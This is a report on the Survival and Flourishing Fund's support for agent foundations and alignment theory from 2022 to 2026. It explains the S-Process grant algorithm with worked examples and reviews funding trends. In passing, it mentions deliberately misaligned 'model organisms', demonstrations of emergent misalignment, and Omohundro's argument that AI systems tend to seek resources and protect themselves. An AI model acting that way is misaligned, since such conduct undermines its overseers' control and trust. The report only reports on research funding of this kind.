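# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for agent foundations and alignment theory, 2022 to 2026

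## The fund, its donors and the research in question

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for donors who want to support humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. Independent evaluators read the applications and recommend amounts, and the donors decide what to pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Most of the money goes to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A small part has gone to agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. SFF's published grants from 2022 to 2026 only partly support its reputation for sustaining this research while other donors turned to experiments on existing AI models.

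SFF's staff call it a "virtual fund". They collect applications, recruit evaluators and publish recommendations, while the donors hold on to their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) states in its general FAQ that SFF is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants, which slightly oversimplifies its role. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, from which the account holder recommends gifts) under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists this fund as a donor alongside Tallinn. From 2021 on, nearly all the money in the rounds comes from outside donors, and they always decide whether to follow a recommendation.

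SFF's starting money also came from Tallinn, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to human survival. In 2019 BERI gave SFF about $2 million from donations that Tallinn had made to BERI. BERI was about to stop handling his giving, and in its notice, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, it put Andrew Critch in charge of the transition.

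Critch had already co-founded BERI when he set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He is a mathematician and a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where much of agent foundations began. His interests include two standard topics in the field, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted) and open-source game theory (how programs should act when they can read each other's code). MIRI received $883,000 across SFF's two rounds of 2020. These connections help explain the fund's reputation, but the evaluators change from round to round, so the founder's interests are weak evidence of what later panels chose.

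Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a separate public benefit corporation whose primary client is Tallinn, does much of the practical work. It develops the grant software, pays grants to for-profit companies, and processes the gifts of SFF's Initiative Committee, which since 2024 has made grants without taking applications.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million across its two 2022 rounds, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 Main Round alone comes to $63.64 million, against an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Most of the money goes to AI, which received about $29 million of the 2025 total of $34.33 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

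### What agent foundations is

One question in the field is when two agents must divide the world into the same concepts. This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because a person who asks a system to protect forests relies on it to have a concept that matches their own concept of a forest. If two minds can predict the world equally well using unrelated concepts, the person can't rely on that match.

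In a toy case that illustrates the researchers' approach, Alice and Bob both watch two long runs of flips, X₁ and X₂, of the same bent coin. Each builds a private model of the flips, and the two models make identical predictions. Alice's model contains a quantity A that she can work out from either run alone. The coin's bias comes very close to this, since a long enough run determines it almost exactly. Bob's model contains a quantity B that accounts for everything the two runs have in common, so someone who knows B learns nothing more about the second run from the first.

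Suppose B is known. Alice can calculate the same A from either run, X₁ or X₂. The two runs are independent given B, so A is independent of itself, which is possible only if A does not vary. Knowing B therefore determines A, and Bob's model already contains Alice's concept, however different the rest of it looks. If A also accounts for everything the runs share, and Bob can also work out B from either run, the same argument applies in reverse and the two concepts match one to one.

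That is a complete proof, and it didn't require training or testing an AI system. Real situations meet the two conditions only approximately, so much of the work is showing that small violations cause only small mismatches. John Wentworth and David Lorell, both listed in SFF's 2025 round, work on this question.

Experimental alignment research, by contrast, studies systems that already exist. A researcher who evaluates a model gives it a set of tasks, such as breaking into a test server, and counts how often it succeeds. An interpretability researcher searches a trained network for the internal structure that produces some behaviour. Either kind of project can give a result within months, and another team can repeat the work.

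The coin theorem is several steps away from any such use. Researchers would first have to show that its conditions roughly hold for things people care about, which are messier than coins. They would then have to show that trained networks contain such quantities, find them in a particular network, and use them to state or check a goal. Each step could fail, and most need experiments that the theorist is not running, so even people who like the research expect it to become useful late, if at all.

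The research is also hard to judge while it is under way. A competent mathematician can check the proof in an afternoon, but whether "can be worked out from either run alone" is the right way to capture what a concept is comes down to taste, and few people have spent enough time on the question to have good taste in it. Because there is no benchmark, a programme that is going nowhere may look much the same from outside as one that is two years from its main result. Critics of funding it usually add that a theory is not much help if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Supporters answer that a finding about one model may not carry over to its successor, while a theorem about agents in general holds for systems that nobody has built yet. That is true of theorems, but it doesn't show that they will be about the right things, so a donor has to bet that they will be.

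SFF has no reporting requirements of its own and generally does not track what grantees do with the money, so donors can't learn from its records whether earlier theory grants worked out.

### Which grants count as theory

SFF does not label grants by research type, so any total for agent foundations rests on somebody's sorting. "Core grants" here means grants to eight recipients whose work is agent foundations or close to it:

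- the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE)
- the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL)
- Dovetail
- the Eisenstat Research Program
- David Lorell
- Orthogonal
- James Payor
- John Wentworth

"Adjacent theory grants" means grants to four groups that mix theory with experiments, tools or training: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS); Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), now called Principles of Intelligence; Timaeus; and the Topos Institute.

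This report treats MIRI separately from both lists. MIRI was the field's best-known organization, but it has since wound down its theory work, so a general grant to it in 2025 doesn't count as a grant for agent foundations in the way that one in 2020 plausibly did. Including MIRI in the core would make funding for its newer work look like support for theory.

The counts cover SFF's evaluator-led rounds. They leave out grants from the Initiative Committee, which gave the Topos Institute a further $400,000 in 2024, including $300,000 to develop its software tool CatColab.

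Seven other recipients arguably belong here. The amounts below are totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of past recommendations and include conditional money.

| Recipient | Amount, 2022–2026 | Why it stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $5,623,000 | $3,247,000 went to its Evals Team, which tested existing models; its theory mostly concerns neural networks rather than agents |
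| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,889,000 | Game theory sits beside strategy work and experiments |
| Simplex | $721,000 | Its theory concerns what trained networks represent, and it tests that theory on networks |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $505,000 | Alignment theory is one line of work among several, including policy |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $471,000 | Nothing in the table ties the grants to AI alignment |
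| Iliad | $179,000 | It brings theorists together, and has a row in 2026 only |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | It works on how people might theorise with AI's help, more than on what agents are |

Some of these distinctions are slight. Like Simplex, Timaeus tests its mathematics on trained networks, and like Iliad, PIBBSS spends much of its effort on bringing researchers together. A reader could fairly move Simplex and Iliad to the adjacent list, which would add $826,000 to that list in 2026.

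The seven total about $9.5 million, roughly two and a half times what the core recipients got over the same years, or about $6.3 million without the Evals Team's grant. Counting all theory-related alignment work would therefore make SFF look much more generous, particularly in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center got $2,179,000 in general support and no core recipient got anything. The narrow list is useful because general support for its members can hardly fund anything except theory, so nobody has to guess how a mixed organisation divided its budget.

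### How to read the grant table

Each row of SFF's table lists a round, a donor, an organisation, an amount, a receiving charity and a purpose. Rows with two donors, including many from 2026, also list two amounts, apparently in the same order.

The amounts are recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that some may never become grants, for instance if the donor finds them too awkward to carry out. Of the $34.33 million recommended that year, $6.15 million had reached recipients by the time of the announcement.

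That early money came from Speculation Grants, which SFF makes before a round ends and deducts from the later recommendation. If the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, the recipient keeps it and gets nothing more, but the table still lists the smaller recommendation. For example, James Payor's 2025 row lists $202,000, although he had a Speculation Grant of $210,000. The gap is much larger for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, whose row lists $85,000 although its Speculation Grant was $235,000.

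An amount with the mark ‡ is a Matching Pledge, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Recipients choose the rate. Timaeus had $206,000 of this kind in 2025 at a rate of 0.75, so it needed about $275,000 from other donors by 30 September 2026 to collect the whole sum, and the table does not show whether it got there. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 total, or 28%. No core grant has a conditional amount, which makes the core totals firmer than the rest. The adjacent groups have several, and MIRI's entire 2025 figure of $1,607,000 has the mark in the full table. (The announcement splits the same sum into a pledge of $1,392,000 and a Speculation Grant of $215,000.)

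Nearly every grant's stated purpose is "general support", sometimes with the name of a project or lead researcher. That is informative enough for Wentworth or Payor, but it leaves unclear what the money paid for at an organisation with thirty staff and four programmes.

The name of the receiving charity can also be misleading. SFF can recommend money for individuals only if a registered charity agrees to receive it for them, so Wentworth's and Lorell's grants went through Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong. Similarly, MIRI is the receiving charity in 2026 for the Eisenstat Research Program and for AI Impacts, a forecasting project, but neither row is a grant to MIRI itself.

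The record is incomplete. SFF warns that its latest recommendations may be missing, and it expects to announce three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, by the end of November 2026. The table's rows for the last quarter of 2019 add up to $920,000, but SFF announced $2.01 million for that round. The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised through its own process. The table has no column separating those grants from the ones SFF's evaluators picked.

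The table lists only successful applications, which is its most important limit for any claim about neglect. SFF does not publish the names of failed applicants or give them feedback. When a theorist is missing from a round, the evaluators may have rejected the application, or the theorist may not have applied, may already have had enough money, or may have lacked a charity to receive the grant. An application can also fail before the evaluators consider it. In its 2026 instructions, SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a Speculation Grant, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. The table lists $55,000 for Orthogonal in late 2023, for instance, and does not show why there is no later entry.

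## How evaluators' judgments become grants

Applications that win a Speculation Grant go to a panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. It calls the donors behind a round Funders, and Tallinn was the only Funder in 2024 and 2025. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", turns the panel's opinions into dollar amounts. Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, developed it, according to SFF's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Each Recommender estimates how much good every extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the software then spends part of the money the way that person would. Recommenders do not vote on applicants, and a grant does not need majority support.

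### Curves, turns and deference

A Recommender begins by drawing a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar given what the applicant has already received. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that is now mostly about AI, describes the work in detail in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He was a Recommender in a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million. In that round, the software had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. The curve was a straight line down to zero unless the Recommender bent it.

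The software then simulates the Recommenders taking turns. Each turn, it gives $1,000 on one Recommender's behalf to the applicant rated highest on that person's curves, counting the money everyone has given so far. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Only comparisons within one person's ratings matter, so doubling every rating would not change that Recommender's choices. The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold". Money for "hold" went back to the Funders for later rounds, so nobody had to spend on applicants they thought useless.

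The Recommenders meet to discuss the results of the early simulations. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic that seems worth the time. After the discussion, they redraw their curves and run the simulation again. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Because the software keeps the curves, SFF can rerun a finished round with a different budget. It did this for *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025), where one scenario adds $5 million to what Tallinn had provided.

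The Funder also draws a curve for each Recommender, showing the value of letting that Recommender direct the next dollar. Together, these curves determine how much of the budget each Recommender controls. In Mowshowitz's round, the Recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

Finally, the Funder can adjust the amounts by hand or ignore them. In the second half of 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. SFF's announcements don't show which amounts a Funder changed at the end, so an outsider can't be sure that a particular theory grant matches the amount produced by the Recommenders' curves.

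### A worked example

Suppose a round has three Recommenders, A, B and C, and the Funder trusts them equally, so that each directs $50,000. There are two applicants: T, a theory group, and E, a group that evaluates existing AI models. Only A sees any value in T. A's curve for it is

10(1 − t/100),

where t is what T has received so far, in thousands of dollars. The first dollar is worth 10, a dollar given after the first $50,000 is worth 5, and money beyond $100,000 is worth nothing. All three Recommenders have the same curve for E:

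6(1 − e/300).

B and C think T is worthless, so they each give E $1,000 on every turn. If A gives only to T, then after n turns each, T has n thousand dollars and E has 2n thousand. A therefore compares 10 − 0.1n for T with 6 − 0.04n for E. T's value stays higher until n reaches about 67, but A runs out of money at 50, so A gives everything to T. T ends with $50,000 and E with $100,000.

Suppose that a single evaluator spends the whole $150,000 according to the average of the three curves. The average for E is the same as before. The average for T is a third of A's curve, because B's and C's curves for T are zero, so T's first dollar is worth about 3.33. The evaluator gives money to E alone until E's next dollar is also worth 3.33, at $133,333, and then divides the remaining $16,667 so that the next dollar is worth the same to each group. In total, T gets $6,250 and E gets $143,750.

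T has lost seven-eighths of its grant, although nobody has changed their mind about it. When the Recommenders take turns, B and C's low opinion of T costs T only the money that B and C control. When one evaluator uses the averages, B and C's zeros also pull down A's rating, and T must compete on that lower average for every dollar in the round, including the $50,000 that A would otherwise have directed.

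The rows below make small changes to the set-up to show what T's grant depends on. They use turns unless the first column gives another order.

| Change to the example | T gets | E gets |
|---|---|---|
| A spends everything before B and C start | $41,667 | $108,333 |
| The Funder trusts A less, so A directs $20,000 and B and C direct $65,000 each | $20,000 | $130,000 |
| All three rate T's first dollar at 3.33, with the same cut-off at $100,000 | $6,250 | $143,750 |
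| All three rate T's first dollar at 3 | $0 | $150,000 |
| A has a conflict of interest and can't fund T | $0 | $150,000 |

If A goes first, E has no money and its first dollar is worth 6, so A starts splitting the money between T and E once T has $40,000. Taking turns helps T because B and C keep adding money to E, which makes A value giving E another dollar less.

In the rows with ratings of 3.33 and 3, no Recommender rates T well above the alternatives. At 3.33, T's average rating is the same as in the original example, but T gets an eighth as much because the enthusiasm is spread evenly. At 3, all three Recommenders think T's first dollar would do half as much good as E's first dollar, and T gets nothing. A theory group therefore gets more money when one Recommender strongly supports it and two think it worthless than when all three find it fairly interesting.

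SFF intends this outcome, and says in its announcements that the system generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited to fund, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. This can be called a "champion rule", though it is only something the arithmetic tends to produce, not a formal rule.

The rule also protects grants that other Recommenders dislike. A Recommender who objects can have SFF put an asterisk beside the grant in the public list, but the money still goes out. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a $667,000 recommendation with two asterisks. The 2021 panel started with a stricter rule that would have let a single objection keep a grant off the public list. Its members unanimously gave up that power because anyone who didn't use their veto would have seemed to endorse every grant.

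Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far, because the process barely distinguishes between a Recommender who finds a project unimpressive and one who finds it actively harmful. He did see people change their minds, though. Several organisations were going to get money until other Recommenders argued that they did harm, and many of them ended up with none. This kind of argument is probably less of a risk for theorists than for, say, a group with an aggressive political campaign. Theorists are more likely to have trouble with a panel on which nobody cares much about their work either way.

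### Speculators, tracks and the averaged evaluator

A theory group needs its first supporter before the panel meets. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, each have a budget for quick grants called Speculation Grants. Approval from any one of them guarantees that an applicant is eligible for the panel's consideration. Payment can arrive as little as a week after the request.

The Speculators who have made their names public include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, so theorists from that circle have people to turn to. But according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the next panel values their grants. Speculators who want to keep their budgets therefore have a reason to favour what they expect a panel to like, and to pass over a theorist they admire if no likely Recommender would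 support that person. SFF still leaves them free to fund such people.

Since 2024, SFF has divided the panel into three tracks. The Main Track has six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that in current politics one side or the other tends to claim each of these values, so a panel that looks for consensus may neglect both. SFF wanted evaluators committed to each value to have their own budget. Applicants can mark an application as relevant to the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track, or both, but Recommenders in any track may fund any eligible applicant, whether or not its work concerns freedom or fairness.

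The Recommenders have used that liberty. SFF acknowledged that they "crossed track boundaries substantially" in 2025. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. That is about $4.7 million per person, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. A year earlier, the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) work out to about $2 million per Main Track Recommender and $1.1 million per Freedom Track Recommender. SFF does not publish amounts for individual Recommenders, but these averages mean that the value of a champion depends a great deal on the champion's track.

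A theory group is also more likely to find a champion on the larger panel. If each Recommender had a one-in-ten chance of being keen on a particular group, independently of the others, a panel of six would include at least one champion 47% of the time and a panel of twelve 72% of the time. Real panels are not drawn independently, however. In 2021 Tallinn listed people he thought would do the job well, then made the final selection using some randomness and some rules of thumb, such as having a variety of perspectives.

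In the same 2024 round, SFF added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that spends its own budget according to the average of all the Recommenders' curves. It works like the single evaluator in the example above, but it joined the panel without replacing anyone. If the example had a fourth, synthetic member with another $50,000, all of that money would go to E, and T would still have its $50,000 from A.

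Unlike taking turns, averaging compares one person's numbers with another's, which is a problem if they use different scales. If A multiplied both ratings in the example by ten, A's own choices would stay the same, but an evaluator who used the raw averages would give T about $51,600 instead of $6,250. According to its 2025 announcement, SFF weights the curves so that each Recommender has equal influence. This presumably prevents the problem, but the announcement does not include the formula.

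The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which follows the panel's average opinion, directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, or about a tenth of the money. In 2025, FAR AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this synthetic evaluator and modest sums from the human ones. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, got all of its $754,000 from human evaluators in the Main Track. A theory group that most of the panel ignores can expect a grant like SecureBio's, but only if an evaluator champions it.

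### Matching Pledges

In 2025, SFF introduced Matching Pledges, which let applicants improve their standing in the algorithm. An applicant that opts in names a baseline amount it wants as an ordinary grant, a fundraising target, and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. A lower rate gives the applicant a bigger advantage but requires it to raise more outside money for each dollar from the Funder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains the calculation. The algorithm first calculates what every applicant would get without pledges, and how much good that money would do according to the Recommenders' curves. It then adds the outside money that the pledge is expected to attract and recalculates the total value. It divides the new value by the old one to get a "leverage multiplier", multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant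 by this number, and runs the allocation again. An applicant without a pledge has a multiplier of 1.

In the example, E would get $100,000 if there were no pledges. Adding up the value of each dollar along E's curve, in thousands, gives 500. Suppose E asks for all of its money as a pledge at a rate of 1, and the algorithm predicts that it will raise the full $100,000 elsewhere. The combined $200,000 is worth 800, so the multiplier is 800/500, or 1.6, and E's first dollar now counts as 9.6 instead of 6. A still prefers T at first, but starts to divide the money after about $11,000. T ends with roughly $39,400 instead of $50,000, losing more than a fifth of its grant because only E promised to raise funds, even though nobody on the panel thinks less of T.

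Raising funds is harder for a lone theorist than for an organisation with a development officer and a mailing list. The rules also exclude donations from the round's own Funders and from anything they fund, so a researcher whose main supporter is Tallinn can't claim a match on Tallinn's other gifts. SFF pays matching money only in amounts of at least $10,000 a quarter. In 2025 the core recipients had no pledges, unlike 29 other recipients, and so presumably got no boost. Outsiders can't work out the size of the effect, because SFF publishes neither the curves nor the multipliers.

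SFF offered matching pledges because it wanted its grantees to depend less on one donor. A pledge that brings in new money is also worth more to a Funder than an ordinary grant of the same size. But some of the outside money would have come anyway. A gift promised before SFF announced the pledge can still count towards the match if the money arrives afterwards.

### Does the process favour legible work?

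Mowshowitz's account of 2021 gives reasons to doubt that the champion rule helps speculative research as much as it seems to. Much of a round happens before the arithmetic, when Recommenders decide what numbers to enter. He listed things that would get an applicant more money, not all of which he approved of. Three are especially relevant to theory: asking for a lot of money, having a legible story about impact, and knowing the right people.

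The shape of the curves favours large requests. Suppose a Recommender rates the first dollar to each of two applicants at 10, and money elsewhere at 4. One is a theorist who could use at most $100,000, and the other is an organisation that could use $1 million. If each curve falls in a straight line to zero at those amounts, the theorist gets $60,000 and the organisation $600,000. Both get 60% of what they could use, but the organisation can probably hire fewer people, while the theorist may have to find another job. If the theorist had made a plausible case for using $200,000, perhaps by asking for a second year's salary, they would have received $120,000. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this. Mowshowitz's panel tried, but he thought their correction fell far short.

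Legibility matters because evaluators have so little time. In 2021 a single Recommender usually did whatever investigation an applicant got, without spending many hours on it, and the panel relied heavily on its members' existing impressions. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after evaluators had done remarkably little research. Under those conditions, applicants benefit from fitting a category that everyone recognises. Mowshowitz gives the example of an organisation that promises a series of AI policy papers, which evaluators can easily accept as doing something. He also worried that people who attempt a few very ambitious projects and have no concrete results to show come to look as if something is wrong with them. Someone three years into developing a theory of abstraction is in much the same position.

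He believed that honest estimates of impact should differ between applicants by factors of ten or a hundred, but nobody on his panel entered numbers that far apart. They more or less ranked the applicants. This may be his most damaging observation for theory, although he doesn't apply it to theory himself. The case for agent foundations usually depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and ratings this close together remove most of that argument. In the example, A rates T's first dollar at 10, and once T has $40,000, A values its next dollar the same as E's first. If A really thought that T's first dollar was worth 1,000, and entered that, T would stay ahead of an unfunded E until it had $99,400.

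*SFF is very suboptimal*, a later critique, contains a similar complaint that Recommenders' curves don't match their opinions. It describes an experienced Recommender whose curves put the value of further money at zero once any applicant had $1.7 million, and who changed them after the critic objected. That mistake would hardly have hurt theorists, who ask for much less, and might even have left more money for them. But it suggests that even a capable Recommender can enter rough numbers, which the algorithm then treats as exact.

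Insider ties are harder to assess. Mowshowitz says they help because insiders hear about the fund and know how to apply, Recommenders can judge them without a long investigation, and people feel more comfortable giving money to someone they know. He was mainly thinking of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and whose organisations received most of that round's money. Agent foundations has its own insiders. Someone who worked at MIRI or has written for years on LessWrong is familiar to many likely Recommenders, who may fund that person without a clear explanation of the work's impact. A mathematician with equally good ideas and no such connections has to rely on the written application, where illegible work is weakest.

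An applicant can also lose a supporter on the panel because the two have close ties. SFF's announcements for 2024 and 2025 do not mention conflicts of interest, so the fullest description of the rules is again from Mowshowitz, and they may have changed since. Recommenders reviewed the list of applicants and declared their conflicts, and the panel voted on each one at its first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could not fund the applicant or join the discussion of it, except to answer questions. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure's application and believed that this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Under a separate rule that SFF has published, when a panel values a Speculation Grant, the software removes the ratings of any Recommender who made that grant as a Speculator.

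When a Recommender steps aside, a small theory group may lose its only supporter, whereas another Recommender can usually take over for a large policy organisation. Few people know agent foundations well enough to be enthusiastic about a particular programme, and many of those who do have worked with the person running it. The last row of the table above shows this case, in which A steps aside, nobody else values T, and T gets nothing. The rule is still sensible, because without it a small circle of friends could fund each other with Tallinn's money.

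How much this hurts theory depends on how scarce money is. In 2021 there was more money than the panel could find good uses for, and any one Recommender with the whole budget would have handed back a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore only had to persuade someone that it was better than "hold". A theory group could get by on mild approval, and its main difficulty was passing the basic checks on competence and trust. This later changed. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) reports finding an abundance of worthy applicants when he returned as a Recommender in 2024, and even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support. When strong applicants compete for the same money, mild approval helps little, so an applicant depends much more on having a champion among the Recommenders. The bias towards legible work then matters mainly for theory groups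 that have no champion, and the choice of Recommenders matters more than any setting in the software.

SFF does not seem to have published a reply to the 2021 essay, though it invited the essay's author back twice. He had suggested that the process begin by funding applicants that most Recommenders would individually support, so that nobody had to spend their share on an obvious choice. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which SFF added later, does part of this by giving widely liked applicants a separate source of money, although SFF does not credit him with the idea. Matching Pledges, however, give a further advantage to applicants who can make their case to outside donors, and those tend to be the ones whose work is easy to explain.

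## 2022 and 2023: other donors turn to experiments, and SFF largely does too

Open Philanthropy was probably the largest donor to technical AI safety research in 2022 and 2023. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, estimated that it recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023, considerably more than in previous years. Cotra led the programme, and until October 2023 she was the only person at the foundation who worked mainly on it.

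She wrote the post to recruit staff, but it also shows what she was funding. Most of her grants had gone to groups that didn't exist before 2021 or to projects that had only just become feasible. The research questions she wanted help with were mostly about experiments, such as how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising, and how to create a good "model organism" of misalignment, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it. She mentioned one mathematical tradition, assistance games, in which a machine is uncertain about what its user wants, and asked whether it could inspire empirical work on language models. In a public question session that month, she said that well over half the value of the projects funded in 2023 would probably come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of emergent misalignment, neither of which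 agent foundations produces.

That is good evidence of a move towards experiments. The evidence that Open Philanthropy deliberately turned away from theory is much weaker. Cotra didn't criticise theory, and one of the jobs she advertised was for a specialist in a subfield, with alignment theory as an example. The programme had changed leaders several times, and she described its current strategy as close to a "fresh slate". She had closed most of the old grant programmes, but she didn't name them in the post. She also hadn't had time to open an application form, so a theorist working alone would have had trouble reaching her even if she had been sympathetic. To show a deliberate turn, one would need to know which theory grants Open Philanthropy declined or did not renew, and why.

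Open Philanthropy also funded some theory. It recommended $1.25 million over two years in general support for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), after an earlier grant in March 2022. ARC's theorists were looking for alignment methods that would work on existing machine learning systems and keep working on much more capable ones. Their work is closer to current AI than most agent foundations research, but it is still largely pencil-and-paper work.

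### The loss of FTX's money

The FTX Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It gave out $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety. These figures come from Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, a machine-written secondary source, and are best treated as approximate. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund's whole staff resigned.

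The collapse affected other donors too. Cotra had only just started making grants, and she spent her first months almost entirely on requests from organisations that had lost FTX money. She did not return to normal grantmaking until late January 2023.

ARC, at least, did not suffer much. It had received $1.25 million from FTX and decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says the decision was easy because ARC still had most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. ARC later returned the money, less expenses. Smaller groups with fewer supporters may have had a harder time, but nothing here indicates that theorists lost more than experimenters.

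The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, remained open to individual theorists. Its grants in 2022 included $72,000 for a retreat for winners of ARC's contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the theoretical problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows (Asya Bergal, 2023, *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*). The fund also supported Tamsin Leake before she founded Orthogonal, one of the eight core recipients. Some of the fund's money came from Tallinn. In the second half of 2023 it received $564,000 through SFF's evaluators and about $198,000 through Lightspeed Grants, so part of what Tallinn gave to theory may be hidden in grants to this fund.

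### SFF's grants in 2022

In the first half of 2022, SFF's five evaluators recommended their largest grant, $1,274,000, for Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. According to SFF, they also recommended $425,000 for ACS, $400,000 for ALTER, and $397,000 for the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. The round totaled $8.06 million.

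The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC, more than a fifth of that round's $10 million. Topos got $653,000, and a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs got $170,000. Judging by its name, that project looks for proofs that some kind of alignment is impossible. This counts as theory, but it is an odd fit among grantees trying to solve alignment.

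No core recipient received anything in 2022. This is slightly surprising, because one of the six evaluators in the second half of the year was Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI and one of the best-known researchers in agent foundations. But the lack of grants is weak evidence of whether the panel liked agent foundations, because Orthogonal did not exist yet and Garrabrant might have had to step aside from any applications by close colleagues.

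SFF's support for theory that year is hard to total, mainly because of the ARC grant. ARC then included both its theory work and the Evals Team, and the grant was for "General Support", so ARC could spend it on either. SFF's records do not show how ARC divided the money, and ARC discussed its finances only as a whole in its statement about FTX.

ACS and Topos together got $1,475,000 in 2022, about 8% of the $18.06 million that SFF distributed. That is the total for alignment theory if ARC spent its whole grant on evaluations. If ARC spent it all on theory, the total was $3,654,000, or 20%. Citing 2022 as the year when SFF was generous to alignment theory therefore relies heavily on the assumption that ARC spent its grant on theory.

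The next ARC grant, in early 2023, went specifically to the Evals Team. This doesn't settle how ARC used the earlier money. The new grant may even have helped the theorists, since ARC no longer needed its general funds to pay for evaluations.

### A larger budget in early 2023

SFF distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023, roughly twice its advance estimate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, joined Tallinn as a Funder. More than a third of the money went to three organisations that work on existing models. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for ARC's Evals Team, two grants totalling $3,091,000 for FAR AI, and $1,098,000 for Redwood Research.

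Topos received $69,000, about a tenth of its previous grant, and had already received the full amount as a Speculation Grant. The core recipients again received nothing.

The announcement lists $460,000 for PIBBSS, but SFF's main table of past recommendations omits that grant. Even with it included, the four adjacent groups received $529,000, or about 2.5% of the money.

Three of the six evaluators allowed SFF to publish their names, and all three have worked on conceptual questions about advanced AI: Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk; Steve Omohundro, known for his argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and protect themselves; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. Impatience with abstract arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the turn to experiments. One or more of the three may have supported a theory group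 that the others ignored, but if so, the effect was small. They may also have thought experiments more urgent, or have received few good theory applications. The published amounts fit any of these explanations.

### Lightspeed Grants and the missing theory money

SFF's main table understates how much money theory was due to get in the second half of 2023, which makes it look as if theory did little better in that period. The table lists $455,000 for Timaeus, $186,000 for PIBBSS, $58,000 for ACS, $55,000 for Orthogonal and $4,000 for Topos. Three of these figures are much too low, and some theorists are left out altogether.

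The reason is Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran at the same time as the SFF round, with Tallinn as the main donor. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited applications from individuals. About five evaluators would assess the applications, and they were chosen partly because their networks included applicants and people who could vouch for them. This arrangement suits theorists who are well known on LessWrong but have no organisation behind them.

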